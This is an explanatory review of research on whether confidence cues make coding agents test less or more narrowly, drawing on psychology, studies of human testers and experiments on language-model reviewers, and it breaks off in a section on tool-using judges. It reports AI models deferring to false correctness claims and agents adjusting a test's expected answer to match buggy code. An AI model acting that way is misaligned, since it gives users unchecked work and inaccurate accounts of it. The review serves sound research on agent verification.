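# Do Confident Coding Agents Verify Less and Test More Narrowly?

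## What the question means and when checking less is reasonable

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it submits its work. Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI to fix bugs, add features and move old programs to new languages. An agent can check its code by running it, and in most set-ups the model decides how much checking to do. Text the model has already read may influence that decision, for example a programmer's statement that a function already works or a note from an earlier session that a task is finished. If the agent then runs fewer tests, or only easy ones, it can submit a bug that one more test would have exposed.

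Psychologists use the term confirmation bias for seeking or reading evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. An agent that checks less after good news is not necessarily showing this bias, because good news is evidence too, and tests take time and money. An engineer who re-tested every component that a trusted colleague had approved would get little done. The question is therefore both whether confidence changes how agents check and whether the change is larger than the grounds for confidence justify.

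### From request to hidden tests

The harness, the software around the model, supplies its tools, instructions and stopping rules. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and notes that these phases blend together. Given a bug report, an agent typically searches the repository for the relevant files, reads them, perhaps runs the program to reproduce the fault, and edits the code. Then it may run self-tests, which are checks it chooses or writes itself, ranging from the project's existing test suite to a throwaway script that prints one value. The output of each command goes back into the model's context, and the model uses it to choose the next step. Researchers call the full record of steps, commands and outputs a trajectory.

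The model usually decides when the loop ends. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude works on an ordinary request until it "judges it has completed the task or needs additional context", then returns "something it believes works".

Experiments also check the agent's work independently. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Their harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single command-line tool and a one-line recommendation to test edge cases. The model chooses whether, when and how to test. After it submits a patch, tests hidden from the agent check whether the patch fixes the issue without breaking what worked before.

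An agent's own test and a hidden test can give different results, as a simple example from *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows. A function fails only when it receives an empty list. The agent overlooks that condition, repairs the function for ordinary lists, and writes a test with an ordinary list, which passes. Because the patch and the test rest on the same misreading of the issue, further tests from the same trajectory may add little beyond reassurance.

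### Where confidence comes from and what it could change

The most obvious source of confidence is a user's claim, such as "I have tested this module, it works." A code comment, a commit message, a progress note or the agent's own summary of earlier work can have the same effect. All of these are correctness claims, meaning statements or signs in the agent's context that code is right or wrong. An experimenter can insert or delete them, and so compare a run of a task with the claim (a cued run) to a run without it (an uncued run). The model's own estimate of whether its code is right can't be deleted from the prompt, so its influence on testing is harder to isolate.

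Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, give reasons to doubt that a user's claim sways models because they wish to please the user. They took multiple-choice questions that four frontier models answered correctly and added a false claim for a wrong answer, varying who made it. The models followed a user more often than a neutral third party, but they followed an apparently credible outside source far more often than either. Telling the models that the user would never see the answer changed little. A lookup tool's result was especially persuasive, and for most of the models a user's report of such a result was nearly as persuasive as the tool's own output. These were factual questions with no code to run, but the finding suggests that a pasted line reading "all tests pass" could influence an agent almost as much as a test run of its own.

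Confidence from any of these sources could change three things, and an agent may be sound on one and poor on another:

- Verification effort is how much checking the agent does, for example how many tests it runs after its last edit.
- Test breadth is how much of the required behaviour the checks exercise, including invalid inputs and inputs at a boundary. In debugging, the counterpart is how many possible causes the agent considers.
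- Evidence weighing is what the agent concludes and does once a check has given a result.

How an agent weighs evidence matters because many self-tests don't produce a pass or fail result. Chen and colleagues counted the statements in agents' test files and found that lines printing a value outnumbered assertions, which compare a value with an expected one and fail if they differ. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged roughly 5 assertions and 20 such prints per task. The model has to read each printed value and decide whether it looks right, so a prior belief can affect its judgment.

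### Wason's game and Klayman and Ha's correction

The classic demonstration of narrow testing comes from psychology. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set conformed. They were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude".

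Most students began with a more specific guess, such as "numbers increasing in intervals of two" or "consecutive even numbers". A student with the first guess might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear each time that the set conforms. Every set rising by two is also a rising set, so sets chosen this way will always conform. Only a set that breaks the student's own rule, such as 2, 4, 7, can show that the real rule is wider. Six of the 29 students announced the correct rule at the first attempt. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *FalsifyBench* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) both report that language models also often test what fits their current guess.

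Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that testing cases that fit a hypothesis is different from trying to confirm it. Psychologists had for years confused the two, and read the game as proof that people look for confirmation when they ought to look for refutation. The paper defines a positive hypothesis test as a test of a case that the hypothesis predicts will have the property in question, and a negative hypothesis test as a test of a case predicted to lack it. Which kind of test can refute a wrong hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is wrong.

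In Wason's game the hypothesis "increasing by two" is too narrow, and only negative tests can refute it. If the true rule were instead "consecutive even numbers", the hypothesis would be too broad, and only positive tests could refute it. For example, the student would expect 1, 3, 5 to conform but would be told that it doesn't. If the true rule were "three even numbers", the two rules would overlap, and either kind of test could refute the hypothesis. A person can therefore "seek disconfirmation" by trying cases outside the hypothesis or by trying the cases most likely to prove it wrong. Wason designed his game so that these are the same, but elsewhere they often differ.

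Klayman and Ha went further, arguing that positive testing is often the better choice. Suppose a tenth of all cases have some property, and an imperfect hypothesis also picks out a tenth of them. Because the groups are the same size, the hypothesis wrongly includes as many cases as it wrongly leaves out. The wrongly included cases are all in the tenth it picks out, while the wrongly omitted ones are spread across the other nine tenths, so testing a case the hypothesis picks out is nine times as likely to reveal an error as testing one it doesn't. A preference for positive tests therefore doesn't prove bias unless we know which kind of mistake is likely.

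### A shipping rule with two bugs

Software testers use the terms "positive test" and "negative test" in a different sense. A positive test uses an input the specification provides for, and a negative test uses an input outside the specification to try to provoke a failure.

A small example illustrates both vocabularies. A shop's specification requires the program to give free shipping on orders of 50 or more and to reject negative totals. The code gives free shipping only when the total is greater than 50 and has no check for negative numbers. It therefore contains two bugs, and four inputs differ greatly in what they reveal about them.

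| Input | Specification | Code | What the test reveals | Software tester's term | Klayman and Ha's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | free shipping | free shipping | nothing | positive | positive |
| 30 | charge | charge | nothing | positive | negative |
| 50 | free shipping | charge | wrong comparison at the boundary | positive | negative |
| -1 | reject | charge | missing check for negative totals | negative | positive |

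In the last column, the hypothesis for the first three inputs is the rule in the code, "orders over 50 ship free". That rule is too narrow, and the input that reveals the bug, 50, falls outside it. For -1, the hypothesis is "the program should accept every total". That is too broad, and the input that reveals the bug, -1, falls inside it. These two inputs each have opposite labels in the two vocabularies. The labels also differ for 30, which is a negative test in Klayman and Ha's sense but finds no bug because it is far from the mistake.

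The example also separates the three effects of confidence. An agent that tries 60, 70, 80 and 200 puts in as much effort as one that tries the four inputs in the table, but it tests much more narrowly. An agent that does try 50 and sees a charge still has to weigh that result. It may correct the comparison, or it may conclude that its own test was mistaken and change the expected answer. The outcome depends on the test oracle, which is whatever decides the correct output. The input 50 exposes the bug if the expected answer comes from the specification, but the test passes if the agent copies that answer from the code.

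### When a test is worth running

To say that an agent checks too little, one needs an idea of enough. Write p for the chance that the code contains a bug, d for the chance that a given test reveals the bug if it is there, L for the loss from submitting it, and c for the cost of writing and running the test. Assuming that a revealed bug gets fixed, the test saves p × d × L on average, so it is worth running when

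p × d × L > c.

Suppose that 30% of the code an agent receives has a bug, that a test would reveal it a quarter of the time, and that the loss from a missed bug is 20 times the loss from running a test. Then p = 0.30, d = 0.25, L = 20 and c = 1. The test prevents an expected loss of pdL = 1.5, which is more than c, so it is worth running.

Now a user adds that the code is correct. How far should that lower p? It depends on how often people say so when it is false. Let users make the claim about 90% of correct code and 60% of buggy code. Out of 100 pieces of code, 70 are correct and 63 of those come with the claim; 30 are buggy and 18 of those come with it too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

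p(bug, given the claim) = 18 / (18 + 63) ≈ 0.22.

The expected saving falls to 0.22 × 0.25 × 20, about 1.1, which still exceeds the test's cost of 1, so the agent should run the test. With these values the break-even point is p = 0.20, and the claim lowers p only to 0.22. If users had made the claim about only 50% of buggy code, p would have dropped to 0.19 and the agent should have skipped the test.

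The claim does justify some reduction in testing, though. Suppose the agent can run a second test that is as powerful as the first and catches bugs independently of it. An agent without the claim should run both, because p is 0.24 after one pass, still above the break-even point, and falls below it only after the second, to 0.19. An agent with the claim should stop after one pass, when p is already 0.18. The claim therefore justifies going from two tests to one, but going to none would be bias. An experimenter who saw only that cued agents run fewer tests could not tell which of these had happened.

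The formula gives less support for narrow testing than for light testing. A general claim that the code works lowers p but doesn't change d. With or without that claim, the input 60 isn't worth running to find either shipping bug, because its d is 0 for both, while 50 and -1 each find one for about the same effort. An agent that has become more confident may therefore have reason to run one test instead of two, but not to choose a weaker test. A specific claim, such as "I have checked negative totals", does affect which test to choose, because it is a reason to test the boundary next.

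Earlier work has also judged belief against a rational standard. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compares people's monitoring of an automated task in a flight simulation with a model of optimal monitoring, instead of counting any lapse of attention as complacency. *BASIL* (2025) treats a user's stated belief as evidence and measures how far it shifts a language model's probabilities and how it changes the model's error relative to Bayes' rule. Shapira and colleagues add that a belief must be judged by the support available at the time. An agent that skipped a worthwhile test was wrong to skip it even if the code turns out to be fine.

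Refusing to change an answer doesn't solve the problem either. Shapira and colleagues included questions the models had first got wrong, paired with claims for the right answer. In this mixed set, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. But Opus 5 also followed a source described as trustworthy only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

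Real values for the formula are hard to find. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) provides the best available evidence on d, from an experiment with 1,962 mutants, which are copies of a program with one small artificial bug each. Tests that agents had added caught 68.1% of the mutants, existing regression tests in the same files caught 45.6%, and the benchmark's own tests caught 77.1%. The value of d for a single self-test is probably much lower, because these figures are for whole sets of tests and planted bugs may be easier to catch than the ones an agent makes through misunderstanding.

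The formula also leaves out false alarms. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test suite can fail on the buggy program, pass on the reference fix, and still accept an incorrect patch or reject a correct one. The first error is a low d. The second adds a cost that can cancel the benefit of testing. In the example above, a test that also failed 5% of correct code, at a cost of 5 per false alarm, would no longer be worth running once the user had made the claim. Tao and colleagues saw something similar when they kept the repairing agent fixed and gave it feedback from tests written by a separate agent. When both agents ran on the same model, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, the tests lowered the share of solved tasks from 61.2% to 57.3%. When the test-writing agent ran on a stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, its tests raised the share to 65.3%.

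Light testing can therefore be a good policy. In the trajectories that Chen and colleagues examined, GPT-5.2 created new test files on 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. GPT-5.2 could still run existing tests or quick inline checks, so 2.4% understates its checking. When the researchers told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write new test files, the models processed 49% and 33% less text, respectively. They solved 13 and 9 fewer tasks out of 500, differences too small to be statistically significant. But the data are also compatible with a loss of about six percentage points for either model, which would matter to a user with a high L.

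We also can't assume that an agent checks the right amount when its context contains no claim. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to read data files in an unknown format. It could probe the format first or run its code straight away, and the relative penalty for each varied. The model probed first every time, whatever the penalties, even after training that rewarded it for keeping them low. It began to adapt once the prompt included estimated probabilities for each format. An agent with a fixed habit like that may check too much when there is no claim, and a claim that makes it check less could bring it closer to the rational amount.

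## Experiments on human testers, and the same guessing game played by language models

Researchers have also studied the habits of human software testers since the early 1990s. In most of these studies, they record which tests people choose without telling them anything about whether the program works. The results show the habits that a claim of correctness would act on, but not the effect of the claim. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, 2017) found 65 articles on such biases, published between 1990 and 2016. Confirmation bias was the second most common topic, with 23 articles. Few of the 65 tested remedies.

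### Testers keep to the specification

*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which people of varying expertise tested software against a specification. Participants tended to test only what the specification said the software should do. Expertise and fuller specifications weakened this tendency but did not eliminate it.

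*Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman, 1994) varied the same two factors and also whether the program contained errors. Senior undergraduates and graduate students in computer science stood in for advanced testers. The researchers sorted tests by equivalence class, a group of inputs that the program should treat alike. In the shipping example, totals of 50 or more form one valid class, totals from 0 up to 50 form another, and negative totals form an invalid class. Tests from valid classes count as positive and tests from invalid classes as negative. The boundary input 50 counts as positive like any other valid total, so the ratio of positive to negative tests doesn't show whether anyone tried the boundaries.

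The specifications came in three levels of detail. The shortest only sketched the program's features, the middle one described what the program does with valid input, and the fullest also covered invalid input. Testers with fuller specifications showed somewhat less bias, but this may not mean they thought differently. Someone who works through a specification line by line will write negative tests if some lines describe invalid input. In a second study, participants talked aloud while testing, and their remarks suggested that most of their ideas about what to test came from the specification.

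The effect of errors in the program is unclear. In some cases their presence strengthened the preference for positive tests. But *Positive Test Bias in Software Testing Among Professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 1993), a review of the group's earlier work, had listed the presence or absence of errors among the factors that may weaken it. The review also reports that testers ran about four times as many positive tests as tests that challenged the program, and that skilled computer scientists who had no specification invented one and still favoured positive tests.

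Whether four positive tests for each negative one is too many depends on where the bugs are and what they cost, which the ratio alone doesn't show. If a fault in ordinary orders would cost a shop 100 times as much as a fault in negative totals, a negative test is worth as much as an ordinary one only when it is 100 times as likely to reveal a bug. But a fifth ordinary order rarely reveals anything that the first four missed. So a tester might be right to start with positive tests but wrong to continue with them.

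### Students with 30 minutes or an hour

Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023) used a different measure in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, because a specification can describe invalid input. They call a test consistent if it checks something the specification states, and inconsistent if it checks something the specification leaves open. For example, if the requirements say that a phone number field rejects letters, a test that enters letters is consistent, even though the input is invalid. If the requirements say only that the field accepts digits, a test that enters the plus sign used in international numbers is inconsistent.

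The original experiment took place at the University of Oulu in Finland, where 42 master's students on a testing course provided usable data. They read the requirements for MusicFone, an app that recommends artists and plans trips to their concerts, and wrote down the tests they would run, but never ran them. Half the students had 30 minutes and were repeatedly reminded of the time, while the other half had an hour and no reminders.

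The researchers compiled a list of 18 possible consistent tests and 50 possible inconsistent ones, and scored each student by the share of each list covered:

z = c/18 − i/50,

where c and i are the student's numbers of consistent and inconsistent tests. A score above zero counts as confirmation bias. All 42 students scored above zero, although their lecturers had encouraged them in every lecture to think up inconsistent tests.

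The score is harsh, since a student with five tests of each kind gets 5/18 − 5/50 = 0.18 and so counts as biased. The students wrote about nine valid tests each, and to score zero, six or seven of those would have had to cover things the requirements never mention. Few testing managers would want that from someone who has time for only nine tests. But the raw counts also suggest bias, with significantly more consistent than inconsistent tests and a large effect.

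Time pressure made no significant difference in this first experiment, although the hurried students gave a median rating of 83 out of 100 for the time pressure they felt, compared with 55 in the other group. The hurried students wrote 174 tests and the other group wrote 197, and nearly all of the difference was in consistent tests. The average bias score was slightly higher in the group with more time.

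Salman and colleagues then ran three replications and pooled all four experiments. In the pooled data, time pressure significantly increased the bias. With only 21 students per group, the first experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its estimate was in the opposite direction, so the pooled result must come from the replications. Results also differed between sites, and none of the measured differences between the sites explained why.

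Working testers see time pressure in much the same way. Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) interviewed twelve of them for *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?* By the testers' own accounts, time pressure pushes them towards confirming what the specification says, while experience pushes them the other way. Even if these accounts are accurate, the shift under time pressure could be reasonable, because a tester short of time has to drop something, and the main functions usually matter most.

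### Bias scores and defects

If a preference for confirmation harms software, people who show more of it should produce more defects. Calikli, Arslan and Bener looked for this link in *Confirmation Bias in Software Development and Testing* (2010). They tested the reasoning of 88 people, a mix of graduate students and employees of four companies, with Wason's number game and a set of card puzzles in which the player must choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Neither development nor testing experience was related to performance in the number game, which conflicts with what the twelve interviewed testers believed about experience.

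The researchers used the number game to compute Wason's index, which is the number of tests that don't fit the player's current guess divided by the number that do. A higher value means less confirmation bias. For five developers at a telecommunications company, they could compare the index with the share of each developer's files that contained defects.

| Developer | Share of files with defects | Tests breaking the guess per test fitting it |
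|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

Calikli and colleagues conclude that bias and defects are correlated, mainly because Developer 1, who had the most defects, gave up on the number game. The index scores don't support this conclusion. Developers 4 and 5 had the most biased scores but the fewest defects, and across all five developers the rank correlation between the index and defects is +0.6, where the theory predicts a negative one. Five people are too few to confirm or rule out a link, and the researchers ask for more data.

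Their results for twelve testers are also hard to interpret. None of the testers whose card choices showed a habit of trying to refute the rule let an above-average number of defects through to customers, but none of them reported an above-average number of bugs either. The testers who reported many bugs also let many through, perhaps because they had the worst code to test.

### A mistake that gives the expected answer

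*There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) is the closest test in humans of whether people's beliefs change how closely they check. Ferman and Finamor gave participants data in which one simple mistake led to a result the participants either expected or didn't expect, and recorded who noticed the mistake.

The participants were 1,036 applicants for research posts at the World Bank, who took a coding test in 2024 or 2025. They first read the results of six real trials of programmes that match teaching to each pupil's level. All six had found positive effects of 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations. The applicants then guessed the effect of a similar programme, and more than 87% chose a value in that range.

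The applicants next analysed data from an invented trial in two states. The accompanying data dictionary explained that 99 meant a missing test score. Anyone who left the 99s in as real scores would find a false effect. In the first state, this effect was about −0.16 for half the applicants, which conflicted with what they had just read, and about +0.15 for the other half, which agreed with it. In the second state, each group got the reverse. With the 99s removed, the effect was close to zero in every case.

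The main analysis covers 788 applicants who had shown they could run a regression. Of these, 7.8% noticed the 99s in the first state when the mistake gave the expected result, compared with 8.8% when it gave the unexpected result. This is the only comparison Ferman and Finamor had specified in advance, and the difference is not significant (p = 0.61).

They got a more precise estimate from applicants who first noticed the mistake in the second state. In the group that saw the expected result first, either the surprising negative effect or the contradiction between the two states could prompt applicants to notice it. In the other group, only the contradiction could, because the second result was the expected one. If a contradiction is equally noticeable in either order, subtracting the second group's share of applicants who noticed at that point from the first group's leaves the effect of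 surprise, which is 1.46 percentage points (p = 0.06). Combining both estimates gives 1.41 points, an 18% increase over the 7.8% baseline (p = 0.051, or 0.028 in the planned one-sided test).

The "almost 20%" in the paper's abstract is therefore suggestive evidence. It depends on a comparison the researchers thought of only after running the experiment. If the sample includes applicants who hadn't shown they could run a regression, the effect shrinks to about one point and is no longer significant. Better coders noticed the 99s more often, but their skill didn't appear to protect them, since the estimated effect of surprise was, if anything, larger for them.

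The effect is small in absolute terms. About 92% of applicants missed the mistake when it gave the expected answer, and about 91% would have missed it when it didn't. The much larger problem was that hardly anyone checked for missing values. A routine check for values like 99 would improve these analyses more than warning people about their expectations.

The difference also doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. After six positive trials, a strongly negative estimate is a sign that something has gone wrong, which makes a check more worthwhile. The applicants who saw the expected result had less reason to check, but they still had some, since the check took little effort and the data dictionary had told them what to look for. Even when people check sensibly in this way, the mistakes that survive are more often the ones that agree with what they already thought, which in code would be bugs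 whose output looks right.

### Language models in Wason's game

Jhaveri and colleagues gave 11 models a version of Wason's game. The count includes three sizes of the open model Qwen3 twice each, with and without a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering. The model plays up to 45 rounds and states its current guess before each test. The starting numbers always fit several rules. For example, 97, 67, 37 fits "all prime numbers", "non-increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime", any of which may be the hidden rule.

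To classify each test, the researchers had another model turn the stated guess into a short program, then ran it on the proposed numbers. A test is compatible if its numbers fit the guess and incompatible if they don't. Klayman and Ha call these positive and negative tests, respectively. Calikli and colleagues used the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests as their index.

Without special instructions, every model ran more compatible than incompatible tests. The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests ranged from 0.72 down to 0.14, or about one incompatible test for every seven compatible ones. Wason's students averaged 1.79 if their first announced rule was correct and 0.24 if it was wrong. The models found between 6% and 73% of the rules, and a higher ratio was associated with more success across models and prompts.

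That correlation could arise because stronger models do better at everything, including choosing tests. The ratio also explains little about why the Qwen3 models improved when their reasoning mode was turned on. The largest model's success rate rose from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and the two smaller models also succeeded more often with lower ratios. They improved despite testing in a more one-sided way, presumably because they drew better guesses from the answers they got.

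Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. "Think-in-Opposites" tells the model to pick one feature of the last example and test numbers with the opposite feature. "Dual-Goal" asks the model to find two rules at once, one for number sets labelled DAX and one for sets labelled MED, which are the sets that break the DAX rule. Both instructions helped the models that reason before answering. The table gives the share of rules found, followed by the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests.

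| Model (reasoning mode) | No added instruction | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21%, 0.15 | 36%, 0.35 | 40%, 0.55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34%, 0.19 | 48%, 0.26 | 58%, 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41%, 0.14 | 61%, 0.54 | 60%, 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35%, 0.32 | 46%, 0.48 | 50%, 0.61 |
| QwQ-32B | 50%, 0.36 | 59%, 0.37 | 58%, 0.81 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73%, 0.66 | 78%, 0.75 | 78%, 0.77 |

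The paper's headline figure, a rise in success from 42% to 56%, matches the average for these six models. For models that answered straight away, neither instruction significantly changed the ratio. Think-in-Opposites raised their success by six percentage points, and Dual-Goal lowered it by six.

Training could replace the instruction. The researchers recorded the tests that Qwen3-32B chose under Think-in-Opposites and trained the same model to choose them without the instruction. Its success rate on new rules rose from 41% to 64%, and its ratio from 0.14 to 0.33. The smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 21% to 59% when trained on tests Qwen3-32B chose under the instruction. It reached 44% when trained on tests Qwen3-32B chose without the instruction, although its ratio barely changed. Some of the smaller model's gain therefore came from imitating a stronger model rather than from testing more incompatible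 cases.

The training carried over to other tasks, but unevenly. In the "Blicket" game, which psychologists designed for children, the player puts objects on a machine to find out which of them switch it on. The trained Qwen3-32B solved 77% of these games, up from 57%, while the small model's gain was too slight to be significant. On AIME 2025 mathematics contest problems, with five more attempts allowed after a wrong answer, the small model rose from 33% to 60%. Because the model knew each time that its answer was wrong, this result is evidence about how a model responds to failure, which is a different skill from looking for failure when everything seems fine. Jhaveri and colleagues list debugging among the settings still to be studied.

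The clearest evidence against treating the ratio as a goal comes from a side experiment in which the three Qwen3 models were given a list of candidate rules and told that all were equally likely. Think-in-Opposites more than doubled Qwen3-14B's ratio, from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79%. Qwen3-32B's ratio also doubled, and its success rate rose by two percentage points. Across all the starting triples and models in this experiment, a higher ratio was still associated with more success, but only weakly. Once a model has a good list of possibilities, running more tests that violate its current guess may add little.

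### When the guess is always too narrow

Klayman and Ha showed that a compatible test can refute a guess that is too broad. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this but defend their measure by saying that their hidden rules are generally broad. However, some of the rules are quite narrow, such as "all cube numbers" or "all end with 1". If a model guesses "all negative" and the rule is "all end with 1", a compatible test such as −2, −4, −6 would show that the guess is wrong.

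Bertolazzi and colleagues built *FalsifyBench* to avoid this ambiguity. Their games use categories of things instead of numbers. For example, the hidden rule might be "animals", and the player might see three vertebrates, "pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis". The examples come from a narrow category inside the broad one, so the player's first guess is usually too narrow. To refute "vertebrates", the player has to test something that isn't a vertebrate, such as three insects. The researchers ran 100 such games of up to 20 turns with each of 12 models, and each model also acted as referee for its own games.

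The best player, GPT-5.2-Chat, found 75% of the rules, and only 27% of its tests were positive. For each model without built-in reasoning, between 66% and 82% of tests were positive, and the best of these models, DeepSeek-V3.1, found 41% of the rules. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the share of positive tests and success was −0.78. In an analysis of all 1,200 games that allowed for differences between models, a ten-percentage-point increase in a game's share of positive tests was associated with an estimated drop of about a third in the odds of success. Mistakes by the referee made no clear difference.

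The researchers also had GPT-5-Mini label how each guess related to the true rule. For 11 of the 12 models, the guess was too narrow on more than half of the turns, as the design intended. Using these labels, the researchers could count the tests that refuted the current guess, and their share ranged from 18% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B. A negative test is useful only when the plausible rules predict different results for it. If a player believes the rule is "vertebrates" and tries three rocks, the test doesn't refute that guess even if the true rule is "animals", because both rules predict that rocks don't fit.

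Both poor tests and poor guesses contributed to failure. In lost games, the models more often made guesses that only partly overlapped with the true rule, and many turned to spelling rules such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one spelling guess in 92% of the games it lost. Better tests can refute such a guess, but the model still has to think of a better one.

### From guessing games to code

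Negative tests probably help a coding agent less than they help these players, because an ordinary test of code can fail. For example, a new function that crashes on every input will fail on the first ordinary order. The games resemble coding most closely when the agent has understood the request too narrowly. The agent that overlooked empty lists is like the player whose guess is "vertebrates".

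The games also give a player 45 or 20 turns with no penalty for using them, so the games can't show whether a model stops testing too early or too late. They measure something like test breadth, but not verification effort.

The greater gap is that neither study varied how confident the players were. In these games the model forms each guess itself, and nobody tells it that the guess is right. The correlations therefore show how useful negative tests are, but not whether a confident model runs fewer of them. The experiments on human testers have the same gap, since they varied expertise, specifications and time but not what testers believed about the program.

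Ferman and Finamor come closer, but all their applicants read the same six trials, so the experiment varied the result rather than the belief. A user who tells an agent that a module works changes what the agent expects before it has run anything. If a wrong but plausible value then appears in the output, the agent may pass over it, as the applicants passed over a positive effect. The agent might also skip the test because of the user's claim, and an experiment in which everyone has to produce a result can't detect that.

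## Reviewers told the verdict in advance

Experiments on language models as code reviewers vary what the model is told beforehand. Researchers keep the code fixed, change a sentence in the prompt and count how often the verdict changes. Most of these reviewers can only read and cannot run tests, so the results show how a model weighs what it reads. One study from November 2026 gave its reviewers tools, so it can also show something about how a claim affects checking.

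### Models that only read the code

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight models whether pieces of code were safe or vulnerable. Some prompts included a verdict of SAFE or VULNERABLE attributed to an automated security analysis, and others varied the author or the wording of the task. The researchers compared recall, the share of vulnerable code that a model flags, between the reassuring and alarming versions of each prompt. Relative to recall under a neutral prompt, the gap averaged 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for the verdict and 18.4% for the author.

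The earlier verdict affected the models differently. On C and C++ code, Llama 3.3's recall was 41 percentage points higher after VULNERABLE than after SAFE, Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 28 points higher, and GPT 5.2's was 9 points lower. The wording of the task had a more consistent effect. A sentence about how recognising safe code keeps development running smoothly lowered recall by an average of 25 points compared with the neutral prompt.

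Alarming prompts didn't make the models better at telling good code from bad. Whenever recall rose, the share of harmless code they flagged rose by almost exactly as much. Shahriar and colleagues regard this as a sign of bias, because inspecting harmless code more closely should not turn up more vulnerabilities. But half the code in the test set was vulnerable, and only about half of the flagged code was, so the models were getting very little information from the code. A reviewer who can learn so little from the code has good reason to rely on someone else's analysis. The models' explanations are harder to defend. When the prompt named a distinguished security engineer as the author, GPT 5.2 correctly changed nine verdicts from safe to vulnerable, but it identified the real flaw in only two of those cases.

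*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) likewise found that telling models that vulnerable code was secure lowered detection in all six models tested. The drop was smallest in the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, where detection fell from 95.7% to 88.8%.

Some experiments combine a claim about the code with an instruction to agree. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026) asked models to grade design flaws such as overlong methods. One prompt began "I am 100% confident that this code is perfectly clean" and asked the model to confirm this by answering "none". Such misleading prompts changed up to 72% of verdicts. A prompt that labelled the user's comment as unverified and made the model list evidence before deciding cut the rate to as little as 12%. Since the misleading prompts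 also dictated the answer, we can't tell how many of the models believed the claim and how many just followed the instruction.

Two studies by Sovrano and colleagues avoid this problem. *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (Sovrano, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of software dilemmas, such as a choice between two designs. Both versions contain the same facts relevant to the choice, but one adds wording that nudges the reader towards the worse option, such as a mention of past success with it. A small logic program confirms that the right choice is the same in both. Across six small or inexpensive models, the share of pairs with different answers ranged from 5.9% for anchoring (leaning on the first figure one sees) to 35.3% for hindsight bias. For confirmation bias, the share was 34 percentage points higher on dilemmas needing the most reasoning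 steps than on those needing the fewest.

The follow-up, *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli, 2026), found that asking the models for step-by-step reasoning slightly raised their sensitivity to the wording, from 12.9% of pairs to 16.1%. Asking them to state the relevant engineering practices first, and then use those to justify the decision, lowered the figure to about 7%. The researchers did not test frontier models and note that these may behave differently.

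A very confident claim can also attract scrutiny. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave models statements such as "I am 80% confident that X" and asked whether the speaker was that confident. The correct answer is always yes, even if X is false. In the five largest models, accuracy on false statements was at least 73% at every confidence level up to 80%, then dropped by 18% to 48% when the speaker was "100% confident". The models' mistakes on false statements came mostly from checking whether X was true, which they hadn't been asked to do, rather than from deferring to a confident speaker. The task involved no code, but the result suggests that a claim of total certainty doesn't necessarily stop a model from checking.

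### A false note for a judge with tools

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied reviewers called judges, which are agents that decide whether another agent has completed its task. A judge receives the other agent's trajectory and can inspect the finished work by running code, querying a database, opening files or searching the web, depending on the task. Its instructions require it to investigate before giving a verdict.

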